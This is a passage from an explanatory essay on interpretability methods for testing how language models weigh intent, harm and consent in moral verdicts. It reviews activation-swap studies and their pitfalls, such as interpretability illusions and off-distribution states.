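This information has a small effect on the verdict. In eight of the smaller models, the researchers found a direction in the hidden state that makes words for morality more likely than words for other standards. In prompts that asked only for a good-or-bad judgment, they removed this direction, reversed it or replaced it with the direction for safety words. In seven of the eight models, this reduced the gap on moral pairs more than on other pairs, usually by 2% to 8%. The replacement resembles a swap of one variable,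 but that variable is the standard that applies, and its new value comes from a list of words instead of another story.

Another set of phrases changed only who would suffer. For example, one phrase is about driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, and the matching phrase is about driving off without fastening your own. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the models separated good from bad conduct more strongly when other people were at risk than when only the person acting was, and no combination showed the opposite.

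These twins come close to testing consent, since adults who risk only themselves have in a sense agreed to the risk. But the child is also more vulnerable than the driver, and the rule about wearing your own seatbelt concerns prudence. The twins therefore can't show whether agreement removes blame. In the eight smaller models, the ten heads carried about the same share of the effect for both kinds of phrase.

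### What the phrase study leaves undone

The moral pairs differ in harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property or loyalty, but Liga and colleagues don't report the head results separately for each of these standards. Their only breakdown counts the neurons that respond differently to pairs about care than to other moral pairs. This count ranged from 13 to 1,900 depending on the model and prompt. The researchers treat such counts as uninformative, because a difference in topic can produce them as easily as a difference in standard. They have released the pairs and results, so someone could analyze the consent pairs separately. There would be about 13 of these if the 80 moral pairs were divided evenly among the six standards.

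Even a separate result for consent wouldn't show that a part of the model carries consent rather than approval. All the main swaps go from a better phrase into a worse one, so either kind of part should make the verdict more favorable. The study has no case in which copying the lack of consent from a fairly innocent story makes another innocent story blameworthy, which would distinguish the two.

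### One event, two accounts

The swaps in *Decoded but Unused* use longer texts, closer in length to the stories a blame test would need. The researchers took 50 dilemmas each from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote each one in three ways: abstract, condemning, and sympathetic to the person who acted. They gave these to Gemma-3-4B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They measured the verdict as the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" when the model was asked whether the actions were justified.

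After tuning, the score was 12.18 higher on average for sympathetic accounts than for condemning ones. Before tuning, it was only 0.04 higher, which could easily be chance. Yet a probe could tell the two kinds of account apart with 92% accuracy before tuning and 97% after. Apparently, the model already represented the difference before tuning, but the difference affected its answer only afterward.

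The researchers explain this with two directions in the model's hidden states. One is the average difference between the states for sympathetic and condemning accounts, and the other raises "Yes" relative to "No". Before tuning, the two were nearly at right angles at every layer, so moving along one had almost no direct effect on the other. After tuning, the angle between them at layer 25 of 34 was about 72 degrees.

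They then copied the hidden state at the last token from one account into the run on the opposite account, using only the tuned model. They measured the effect with the usual patching score, R = (patched − base) / (source − base), which is 1 when the patched verdict matches the source's. At layer 20, R was 0.885 for copying from a condemning account into a sympathetic one and 0.521 for the reverse. Both figures come from the 83 dilemmas on which the two original scores differed by at least 2.

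The average scores were about −12 for condemning accounts and 0.1 for sympathetic ones. In a dilemma with these scores, the condemning state would lower the sympathetic account's score from 0.1 to about −10.6. The sympathetic state would raise the condemning account's score from −12 to only about −5.7, and the model would still answer "No".

The researchers suggest that the tuned model condemns by default, so a swap toward condemnation works with that tendency and a swap toward sympathy works against it. The score of about −8 for the abstract accounts fits this explanation. The exact recoveries are less certain, since they fell to 0.787 and 0.234 on the 65 dilemmas with original scores at least 4 apart. Dividing by a small gap between scores can produce a large ratio, so the dilemmas with closer scores may have inflated the original recoveries.

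### A four-dimensional difference

If the hidden state at layer 20 already contained the finished verdict, R should be near 1. To test this, the researchers removed parts of the state and measured how much the gap between sympathetic and condemning accounts shrank. They removed either the "Yes" over "No" direction or a subspace of four directions that captured most of the difference between the accounts, which they adjusted to be perpendicular to the "Yes" over "No" direction.

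| Layer | "Yes" over "No" direction | Four perpendicular directions | Largest effect of 20 random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 82% | 23% |
| 25 | 65% | 82% | 5% |
| 28 | 81% | 52% | 29% |

Most of the difference between the accounts is not in the form of a "Yes" or a "No" at layer 20, but much of it is by layer 28. The middle layers therefore contain something that later layers convert into the answer, as when Llama represented "second drink" before it represented "coffee".

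That something could still be a verdict. The model might represent approval differently at layer 20 and convert it into "Yes" later, and that earlier representation would also be perpendicular to the "Yes" over "No" direction. The table also comes from removing the subspace, not swapping it. Copying only the components along those four directions from one account to another would be closer to an interchange intervention, but the experimenter would still need a hypothesis about what each direction represents.

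### Is a sympathetic account a shortcut?

The title and abstract attribute the shift to framing, the way someone tells a story. But the two dilemmas the researchers print in full suggest that the facts also differ a good deal between the two accounts. If the facts were the same, a change of 12 logits would be strong evidence of a shortcut.

One is about a man who unleashes a weapon that will kill most of the world's population. In the sympathetic account, he explains that every other nation has agreed to exterminate his people and that he found no other way to save them. In the condemning account, a refugee boy killed by the weapon says the man saw him beforehand, wept, and went ahead anyway. The boy knows nothing of the extermination plan. Readers learn the man's motive and lack of alternatives from the first account, and learn from the second that he knew he would kill innocent people.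 In Malle and colleagues' path model, good enough reasons reduce blame for an intentional act, so a more lenient verdict on the first account could be correct.

The other dilemma is about Hodor, a servant who dies holding a door shut so that the people he serves can escape. In the sympathetic account, he "did not hesitate". In the condemning one, he "did not understand what was being asked" and could not have refused. The accounts differ on whether he consented. They also seem to be about different people's actions, with praise for Hodor in the first and blame for those who used him in the second. Answering "Yes" to one and "No" to the other therefore wouldn't be inconsistent.

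The researchers' own controls support the same conclusion. In ten dilemmas they kept the style, length and emotional vocabulary the same across accounts, and the shift was still 10.78. Emotive words can't explain most of that shift, so different facts probably do, though ten dilemmas is a small sample.

Another control replaced the names in 40 of the *Attack on Titan* dilemmas with labels such as "Civilian R". The shift fell from 8.96 to 6.19, so some of the original effect may have come from information the model had memorized about the characters. The plots remain recognizable without the names, so memorization could also have contributed to the remaining shift.

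Tone alone also doesn't explain the exceptions well. In 17 of the 100 dilemmas, the tuned model was *less* lenient toward the sympathetic account. In 15 of these, a wrongdoer, such as an abusive parent or a war criminal, narrated that account in the first person. A model that followed the narrator's attitude would have been more lenient there too. The researchers conclude that when the act is clearly wrong, the model responds to what the person did. Another possibility is that a confession makes it clearer that the person acted knowingly.

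So the hidden state at layer 20 probably carries a mixture of motive, necessity, consent, attitude and perhaps a preliminary verdict. The swap shows that this mixture affects the answer. To separate its parts, the researchers would have needed stories that vary one part at a time, as the piercing template does, but they didn't write any.

### Does moral judgment begin with instruction tuning?

The evidence in *Decoded but Unused* is too narrow to show that models make moral judgments only after instruction tuning. The swaps cover only the tuned model, and R would be nearly useless before tuning because the two scores are almost equal then, so calculating it means dividing by a number close to zero. The comparison between tuned and untuned versions also covers only one model, with four billion parameters. The researchers tested nine other tuned models, all of which favored sympathetic accounts,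 but did not test their untuned versions.

The untuned model may also just have been bad at yes-or-no questions, since untuned models continue text and won't necessarily give a considered answer to a question at the end of a story. Liga and colleagues gave seven untuned models sentences to complete, and all of them distinguished better from worse conduct. On moral pairs, the effects were also distributed similarly across the heads before and after tuning, with a correlation of 0.88 to 0.96 in six models and 0.78 in the other. A swap test on untuned models therefore seems feasible if the prompt suits them.

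### The Knobe effect

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe described what is now called the Knobe effect, in which people more readily call a side effect intentional when it is harmful. This is odd because the agent foresees the side effect and doesn't care about it in both the good and the bad case.

Raimondi and colleagues tested models on 80 scenarios from an earlier study of people, half with bad side effects and half with good ones. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows it will kill babies and doesn't care. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill intentionally caused the deaths. The researchers collected 283 ratings per scenario from each model, before and after fine-tuning.

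| Model | Before: bad effects | Before: good effects | Gap | After: bad effects | After: good effects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |

In a separate study, 22 people rated 20 of the same scenarios. Their average ratings were 7.62 for bad side effects and 4.47 for good ones, a gap of 3.15. After tuning, Gemma's gap was a little larger than the human gap, and the gaps for Llama and Mistral were about half as large. In a bigger Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, tuning increased the gap from 0.39 to 6.07.

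Raimondi and colleagues suggest that training on text prediction teaches models which words go together without making their judgments consistent, and that fine-tuning toward human preferences then strengthens a latent asymmetry. As with the framing study, the explanation could be more mundane. The untuned models' average ratings all fall between 3.5 and 5.6, which could also happen if the models often wrote a number without applying the question to the story. A few worked examples in the prompt could help rule this out.

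In the three models in the table, fine-tuning also raised the ratings for *good* side effects, by 1.2 to 2.8 points. So it made these models more willing to call both good and bad foreseen side effects intentional, though the increase was larger for bad ones. But in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the average rating for good side effects fell from 4.44 to 3.76.

### A tuned model with an untuned start

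To find where the effect arises, the researchers gave the same scenario to a model before and after tuning. They replaced the tuned model's hidden states after one layer with those of the untuned model, then ran the tuned model's remaining layers, repeating this for each layer. Swapping at the most effective layer reduced the gap between bad and good side effects from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma.

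The researchers conclude that the effect is located in a specific set of layers and that replacing the activations at one critical layer can remove it, but their procedure supports a weaker conclusion. The hidden states after a layer contain everything that the earlier layers pass on, so replacing all of them after layer 11 creates a hybrid of the untuned model's first 11 layers and the tuned model's later layers. If the gap disappears, the tuned model's later layers can't produce it from the untuned model's states. Undoing any of the changes that tuning made in the first 11 layers could have removed the gap, as could a mismatch between the two models' layers.

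Reporting the best layer also makes the result look cleaner. With dozens of layers to choose from, at least one is likely to show a gap near zero by chance, particularly since the untuned models already had small gaps. A gap of zero could also mean that the hybrid gave every story the same rating. The researchers don't report the separate averages for good and bad side effects after the replacement.

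They did check that the hybrids still worked on four general benchmarks, replacing the states after layer 11 in Llama, 15 in Mistral and 19 in Gemma. Average accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. But Mistral fell from 56% to 46% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and gains on other benchmarks offset this in its average. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, all three hybrids scored closer to the untuned model than to the tuned one, as one would expect if the replacement undid much of the tuning and not just one bias.

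Both runs used the same story, which is a more basic limitation for a test of blame. The swap changed which model had processed the story, but not Bill's intent or the harm. To test how harm affects judgments of intent, researchers would copy the state for harm from a model's run on a story with a bad side effect into the same model's run on a story with a good one, and then ask about intent.

### An arrow from harm to intent

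The graph of human blame already needed a path from harm through what people infer about the agent's mind. The ratings suggest that a graph for tuned models needs one too, although the blame formula leaves it out:

harm → attributed intent → blame

Suppose a story says that Nina foresaw a side effect and didn't care about it. Without harm, the model attributes no intent to harm. With harm, it attributes some, say 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number is invented, like the formula's coefficients. If I now stands for attributed intent and there is no consent, the formula gives

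0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.41.

Without the extra arrow, harm would raise blame only from 0 to 0.2. With it, swapping harm alone raises blame just past 0.4, the threshold for blameworthiness. An experimenter who used the original formula would record the swap as failed and might suspect that only outcomes affect the model's verdicts, even though the model would be judging roughly as people do.

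The result would also depend on which layer the experimenter made the swap in. If the model had already computed Nina's intent by that layer, the new harm would not change that intent, and blame would be 0.2.

The arrow probably matters less in the piercing stories, because the text states where Nina meant the needle to go. In the Knobe scenarios, the agent foresees the effect but doesn't aim at it, so she doesn't intend it by the narrow definition of intent. Yet the tuned Gemma model's average rating of "intentionally" for the harmful cases was 9.92 out of 10, so its ratings evidently measure something broader than whether the agent aimed at the result.

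They might even measure blame. A model could first judge Bill's conduct terrible and then call it intentional for that reason. Raimondi and colleagues' ratings are consistent with blame leading to attributed intent or the reverse.

A swap could distinguish between the two explanations. The experimenter would copy harm into Nina's story twice, once letting everything after it change and once holding the state for her intent at its original value. If harm affects blame through attributed intent, blame should be 0.41 in the first run and 0.2 in the second. If the model attributes intent only after assigning blame, blame should be the same in both runs.

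## When can a successful or failed swap mislead?

Those two runs would answer the question only if the swaps did what the experimenter thinks they did. A swap can produce the predicted verdict in a model that doesn't normally use the copied part. It can also fail in a model that weighs the factor much as people do.

### A route the model never uses

Suppose one component of a model outputs two numbers, a and b. a is 1 in stories where Grace means harm and −1 where she doesn't, but later layers don't use it. b is 0 in every story, although a higher value would make later layers shift the verdict toward more blame for Grace. The component therefore plays no part in the verdict, and the information about intent that the model does use passes through other components.

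Now swap intent from the intentional poisoning, where the component outputs (1, 0), into the accident, where it outputs (−1, 0). Copying a changes nothing because later layers ignore it, and copying b changes nothing because it is 0 in both stories. But copying along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 gives

(−1, 0) + [v · (1, 0) − v · (−1, 0)] v = (−1, 0) + √2 v = (0, 1).

Now b is 1, and blame rises. The swap has used a difference in a number that doesn't affect the model's output to change a number that would. Distributed alignment search looks for directions that produce the predicted answer, so it could easily select this diagonal.

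Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and report a case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In their task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a bottle of milk to somebody, and the model should answer "Mary". They used distributed alignment search to find two directions for swapping information about which name came first. One was among the neurons of a block that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and the other was in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much of the gap between the two names' logits each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the other name.

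| What they swapped | Block of neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction, minus the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the block of neurons, most of the swap's effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and the effect vanishes when the block's whole state is swapped. The residual-stream direction passes both checks, though the first is looser there. Every direction in the residual stream can affect something downstream, so the first check tests only whether the three attention heads that produce most of the effect ignore part of the direction. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the block's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the swap's success doesn't depend on anything the block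 had learned.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the misleading swap barely succeeded. It changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. The logit measure can show a large effect even when behavior doesn't change. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half the gap between the two names disappears, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so closing half the gap with one of them is a large effect.

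Wu and colleagues also argue in their reply that removing the ignored part of a direction can lead researchers to reject a good one. Makelov and colleagues' toy network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third number carries x to the output, so swapping it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 correctly raises the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues remove the ignored part of this direction and swap along what remains, the output rises only to 1.8, a fifth of the original increase.

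That result depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than length 1. If we scale it back up to length 1, the swap gives 5 again. But the supposedly illusory direction in the same network also gives 5 after rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction and both reduce to it. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check works. GPT-2's block is a better test, since it has 3,072 neurons and passes on only 768 dimensions.

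Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and see these cases as discoveries about how networks distribute information. A block could contain two records of the same variable that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but doubt that it happens in every block where such a direction exists. For moral verdicts, the swap would show that the component *can* change blame, but we want to know whether it normally does. An experimenter who finds a direction for intent should therefore also swap the whole component between two stories that differ only in intent, such as the intentional poisoning and the accident. If the verdict doesn't change, the smaller swap's success is suspect. Searching in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, reduces the risk.

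### Maps that fit almost any theory

Distributed alignment search can only rotate the hidden state before swapping part of it. The definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps, as long as they are reversible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that solves the task.

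The proof also requires that the inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, that different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer, and that every layer has some state that leads to each possible answer. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables. Under these conditions, a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table. Each story has its own hidden state, so the map can send each combination of base and source to a state that happens to produce the required answer.

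If a model gave the same verdicts as people on all eight coffee stories, one unrestricted map could make it fit the blame formula, and another could make it fit a rule about loaded words that gave the same eight verdicts. We then couldn't use perfect swaps to determine whether the formula or the rule correctly described the model.

Sutter and colleagues found that this can happen in practice. They tested Pythia language models of several sizes on the task about Mary and John. The two smallest, with 31 million and 70 million parameters, never learn the task. Yet flexible maps achieved perfect swap accuracy on untrained, randomly initialized models of every size. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on a fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task.

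The flexible maps did much worse when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. This suggests they had partly memorized the training names. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn one that works on new inputs.

Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem but assumes that the model stores each variable in a linear subspace. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some features aren't stored this way, and consent could be one of them. Suppose that at some layer, one number records whether Omar accepted a piercing in his ear (1) or his nose (−1), and another records which of the two Nina pierces. He has consented to what she does if the numbers match. No single direction separates the matching pairs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), from the mismatched ones, so a linear search for consent would fail at this layer, while a flexible map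 could succeed.

We could reasonably say that the linear search is right, because the model has stored what it needs to work out consent but hasn't compared the two numbers yet. But that conclusion depends on which maps we allow. Geiger and colleagues connect this choice to an old problem in philosophy: if a physical system computes anything that some mapping can match to it, computations are too easy to find. They warn that looser mappings can also allow too many claims about what a system represents.

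Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade off a map's accuracy against its complexity, and advise deciding case by case. To check a result for consent, the experimenter could run the same search on an untrained copy of the model and test both results on new scenarios. If the search does nearly as well on the untrained copy, the success comes from the map rather than from anything the model learned. If a linear map fails and a more flexible one then succeeds, that would be a reason to search later layers, where the model may have made the comparison.

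### States that no story produces

In the two-number example, the swap produced the state (0, 1), which no story produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that interventions often produce such states. Each half of a swapped state comes from a real prompt, but there may be no real prompt that produces both halves together.

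Grant and colleagues use an example to show how a swap can produce an abnormal state. Suppose a model's normal states fill a disc of radius r around zero. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the center, or about 41% farther out than the disc's edge. They also measured the shift in real models for three methods: adding average differences, reconstructing states with sparse autoencoders, and swapping with Boundless DAS. With each method, the altered states differed more from normal states than two sets of normal states differed from each other.

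Such a shift is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't change what later layers compute. For instance, a later layer's output might depend only on whether a number is positive, so a value of 5 would have the same effect as a normal value of 3. The shift is more worrying if it activates part of the network that is normally inactive.

A swap can produce the answer a hypothesis predicts through a route the network doesn't normally use. One of Grant and colleagues' small networks classifies an input as A if any of three units is active. Real A inputs activate only the first or second unit, and real B inputs activate none. When the researchers add the average difference between A and B to a B input, the network classifies it as A with a score of 0.5, which is also a normal score for an A input, but the third unit produces that score. In an extended version of this network, the same altered state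 leads to the expected answer in some contexts and an unrelated one, C, in others.

Similarly, when an experimenter swaps harm from the accidental poisoning into the failed attempt, the model might give the predicted rating of 3 because the altered state is strange, not because it combines harm with intent. The experimenter can compare the altered state with those from many real intentional poisonings and check whether the same later components respond to both. Varying the rest of the prompt would also help, since the altered state may have effects that appear only in certain contexts.

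Grant and colleagues propose reducing the shift while searching for the subspace. For each swap, they average the normal states that have the variable values the altered state should have. They then penalize the search in proportion to ε, a weight they choose, for producing altered states far from that average:

total loss = loss on the answers + ε × distance from the normal average.

For the harm swap, the average would come from real stories with intent and harm but no consent.

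On artificial data, the shift was 0.032 when the search was based on answers alone and 0.007 when it used only a version of the distance penalty. Swap accuracy stayed above 99%, and subspaces found with the penalty transferred better to new classes. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding a small penalty to the usual loss also reduced the shift without reducing accuracy. But the penalty doesn't distinguish harmless shifts from harmful ones, and Grant and colleagues stress that a hidden route may still be active even when the shift is smaller.

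### One copy among several

A swap can also fail because it changes too little. Wu and colleagues swapped the order of the names in individual attention heads of one GPT-2 layer, and every head scored 0%. But swapping a single direction in the layer's combined attention output worked 48% of the time. Swapping the two most important heads together worked less than 20% of the time, so the information seems to be spread across many heads. An experimenter who tried only one head at a time would have concluded that the layer didn't carry information about name order.

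Some components may also act as backups. Makelov and colleagues mention earlier work in which normally inactive components took over when researchers disabled another. A swap could change the model's main record of a factor without changing the verdict, because a backup still holds the old value.

Harm is especially prone to this problem because stories often mention it more than once. If a coffee story mentions the co-worker's collapse, the ambulance and the funeral, swapping the state at "collapse" leaves two other signs that she died. The piercing template mentions the outcome only once, but the model may still copy that information to several later tokens.

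To test whether the model holds several copies of a factor, the experimenter can swap all the likely locations at once, then repeat the swap leaving out one location at a time. If the joint swap works and single swaps don't, the model probably has several copies. The joint swap needs the same precautions as a single swap against replacing the story or changing the other factors.

### A factor that matters only in some stories

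A causal model can work well on some inputs even if its average result is poor. To find these inputs, Li and colleagues draw a graph in which each prompt is a point, and connect two prompts if swaps in both directions produce the predicted answers. They then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible connections exist, and train a classifier to predict which new prompts belong to it.

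One of their tests uses lists of ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about who filled a certain container. The hypothesis is that the model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, finds the answer by its position in the list. This worked well for questions about the first three statements and the last one, although the hypothesis looks poor overall because only 24% of pairs were connected. When a classifier used the model's internal features to select suitable new prompts, swaps among them gave the predicted answer 98% of the time. With a classifier given only the position in the list, the figure was 90%.

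A high score within a group can also mislead. Li and colleagues tested a subspace expected to carry the language people speak in a city. Swaps worked only 14.3% of the time overall, but about 98% of the time among English-speaking cities or among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between London and Sydney should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would also score well on such pairs. The researchers conclude that this subspace separates a few large language groups instead of representing language in general.

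In the coffee stories, a model might consider intent only when somebody gets hurt. In the stories without consent, swapping intent between the accident and the intentional poisoning would then work, but swapping it between the benign story and the failed attempt would not. The average success rate over these swaps would be 50%. It would be wrong to conclude that the model has no variable for intent, or to say that it judges as people do, since people blame Grace for the failed attempt.

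Reporting results separately for stories with and without harm would show the difference. Choosing the successful group after seeing the results would make almost any hypothesis look good, so researchers should also be able to predict which new stories belong to that group.

Failed swaps can also help researchers find a better causal model. In a logic task, Li and colleagues started with only the final answer as a variable. By repeatedly examining which swaps failed, they recovered the intermediate steps and showed which of two equivalent formulas the network was using. If intent swaps failed mainly in stories where Grace seemed careless, the blame formula might need a variable for negligence. Li and colleagues' examples mostly involve one variable at a time, so clean groups could be harder to find when intent, harm and consent interact.

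### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model can also hold information that its answer doesn't reflect. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) studies questions whose text contradicts common sense, such as one set in a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 of these questions, a probe recovered the answer supported by the text at least 96.9% of the time in each of eight models. The models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

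The form of the question greatly affected the score. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 26.3% on yes-or-no questions about whether one thing caused another, and 98.8% when it had to choose between two labeled options, one for each direction of causation.

Ding and Zhang then tried to correct the yes-or-no answers from inside the model. Changing the hidden state along the single direction they had found shifted accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, too little to detect with their sample. Replacing the entire state at the last token with one from a matching common-sense question corrected 57.1% of the 42 questions the model had got wrong. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the replacement came near the end of the network, where the state may already contain the other question's answer.

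The probe results need similar caution. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the labels in their main test are partly mixed up with the question format, and a probe trained on one wording often transferred poorly to another. They put more weight on a controlled test with six kinds of causal story. But both the probe and the yes-or-no answers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were always right in that test, so it shows no gap between what the probe can detect in the model and what the model answers. The effect of the answer format is the more useful finding for swaps.

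Consent could have the same problem. Most people would consider it wrong to make a co-worker sick, so a model might answer "wrong" even when the co-worker has asked for the nauseating powder. Swapping consent would then leave a yes-or-no verdict unchanged. The same swap might still lower a rating on a scale from 0 to 100, or change the choice between "Grace wronged her" and "Grace did not wrong her".

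Before swapping, the experimenter should ask the model for verdicts on the unaltered stories in several formats and check which verdicts change with consent. If none do, even though the model correctly answers whether the co-worker agreed, a failed swap isn't misleading, because the model has the information about consent but doesn't use it to reach a verdict.

### Models that reason in writing

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model writes that Nina was trying to miss Omar's ear, and an experimenter then swaps her intent at the last token before the verdict. Later attention heads can still get the original intent from the written sentence, so the swap could fail even though intent decides the verdict.

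Swapping earlier, while the model reads the story, doesn't fully solve this, because a swap after layer 15 leaves the model's representation of the story in the first 15 layers unchanged. Every word the model then writes passes through those layers, so the model has many chances to pick up Nina's original intent and restate it.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) cites earlier studies that found attention heads reusing previous written steps as a kind of external memory. The paper's own experiments show how much the position of a swap can matter, although the model studied, a three-layer transformer trained on arithmetic, reasons in a series of hidden vectors instead of text. Given three numbers, it multiplies the first two and adds one, then multiplies the result by the third and adds one again, keeping only the remainder after division by 50 each time.

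The researchers changed one of the numbers and then restored part of the model's state from a run with the correct number. When they changed the second number, restoring the state at the start of the reasoning always recovered the right answer, but restoring it at later steps never did. When they changed the third number, restoring the state at any of the six reasoning steps failed, but restoring it at the answer position always worked. Someone who tested only the last reasoning step would have concluded that neither number mattered.

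This is a small model with one narrow skill, so the exact positions won't carry over to moral reasoning in text. A similar difficulty may help explain why Yu and colleagues' steering worked less consistently when applied before the written reasoning than after it, since that reasoning could have restored the original information.

To find out where intent has its effect, the experimenter could swap it in the accidental piercing in three ways.

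| Where the swap happens | What the model writes | What a changed verdict would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| In the story | New reasoning | Intent affects the verdict, possibly through the text |
| In the story | The original reasoning, held fixed | The model also uses its record of the story directly |
| In the story and where the reasoning restates intent | The original reasoning, held fixed | The two records together can determine the verdict |

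If the verdict changes only in the third case, a swap in the story alone would have given a false failure. The first case needs many repetitions and the same-intent control, because newly written reasoning can vary by chance.

Results from a model that answers immediately may not apply when the same model reasons first. Asking Ding and Zhang's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason step by step raised its share of "yes" answers on the common-sense-defying questions from 11.3% to 78.7%. A change that large makes it risky to assume the model reaches its verdict the same way with and without written reasoning, although more "yes" answers don't necessarily mean more correct ones.
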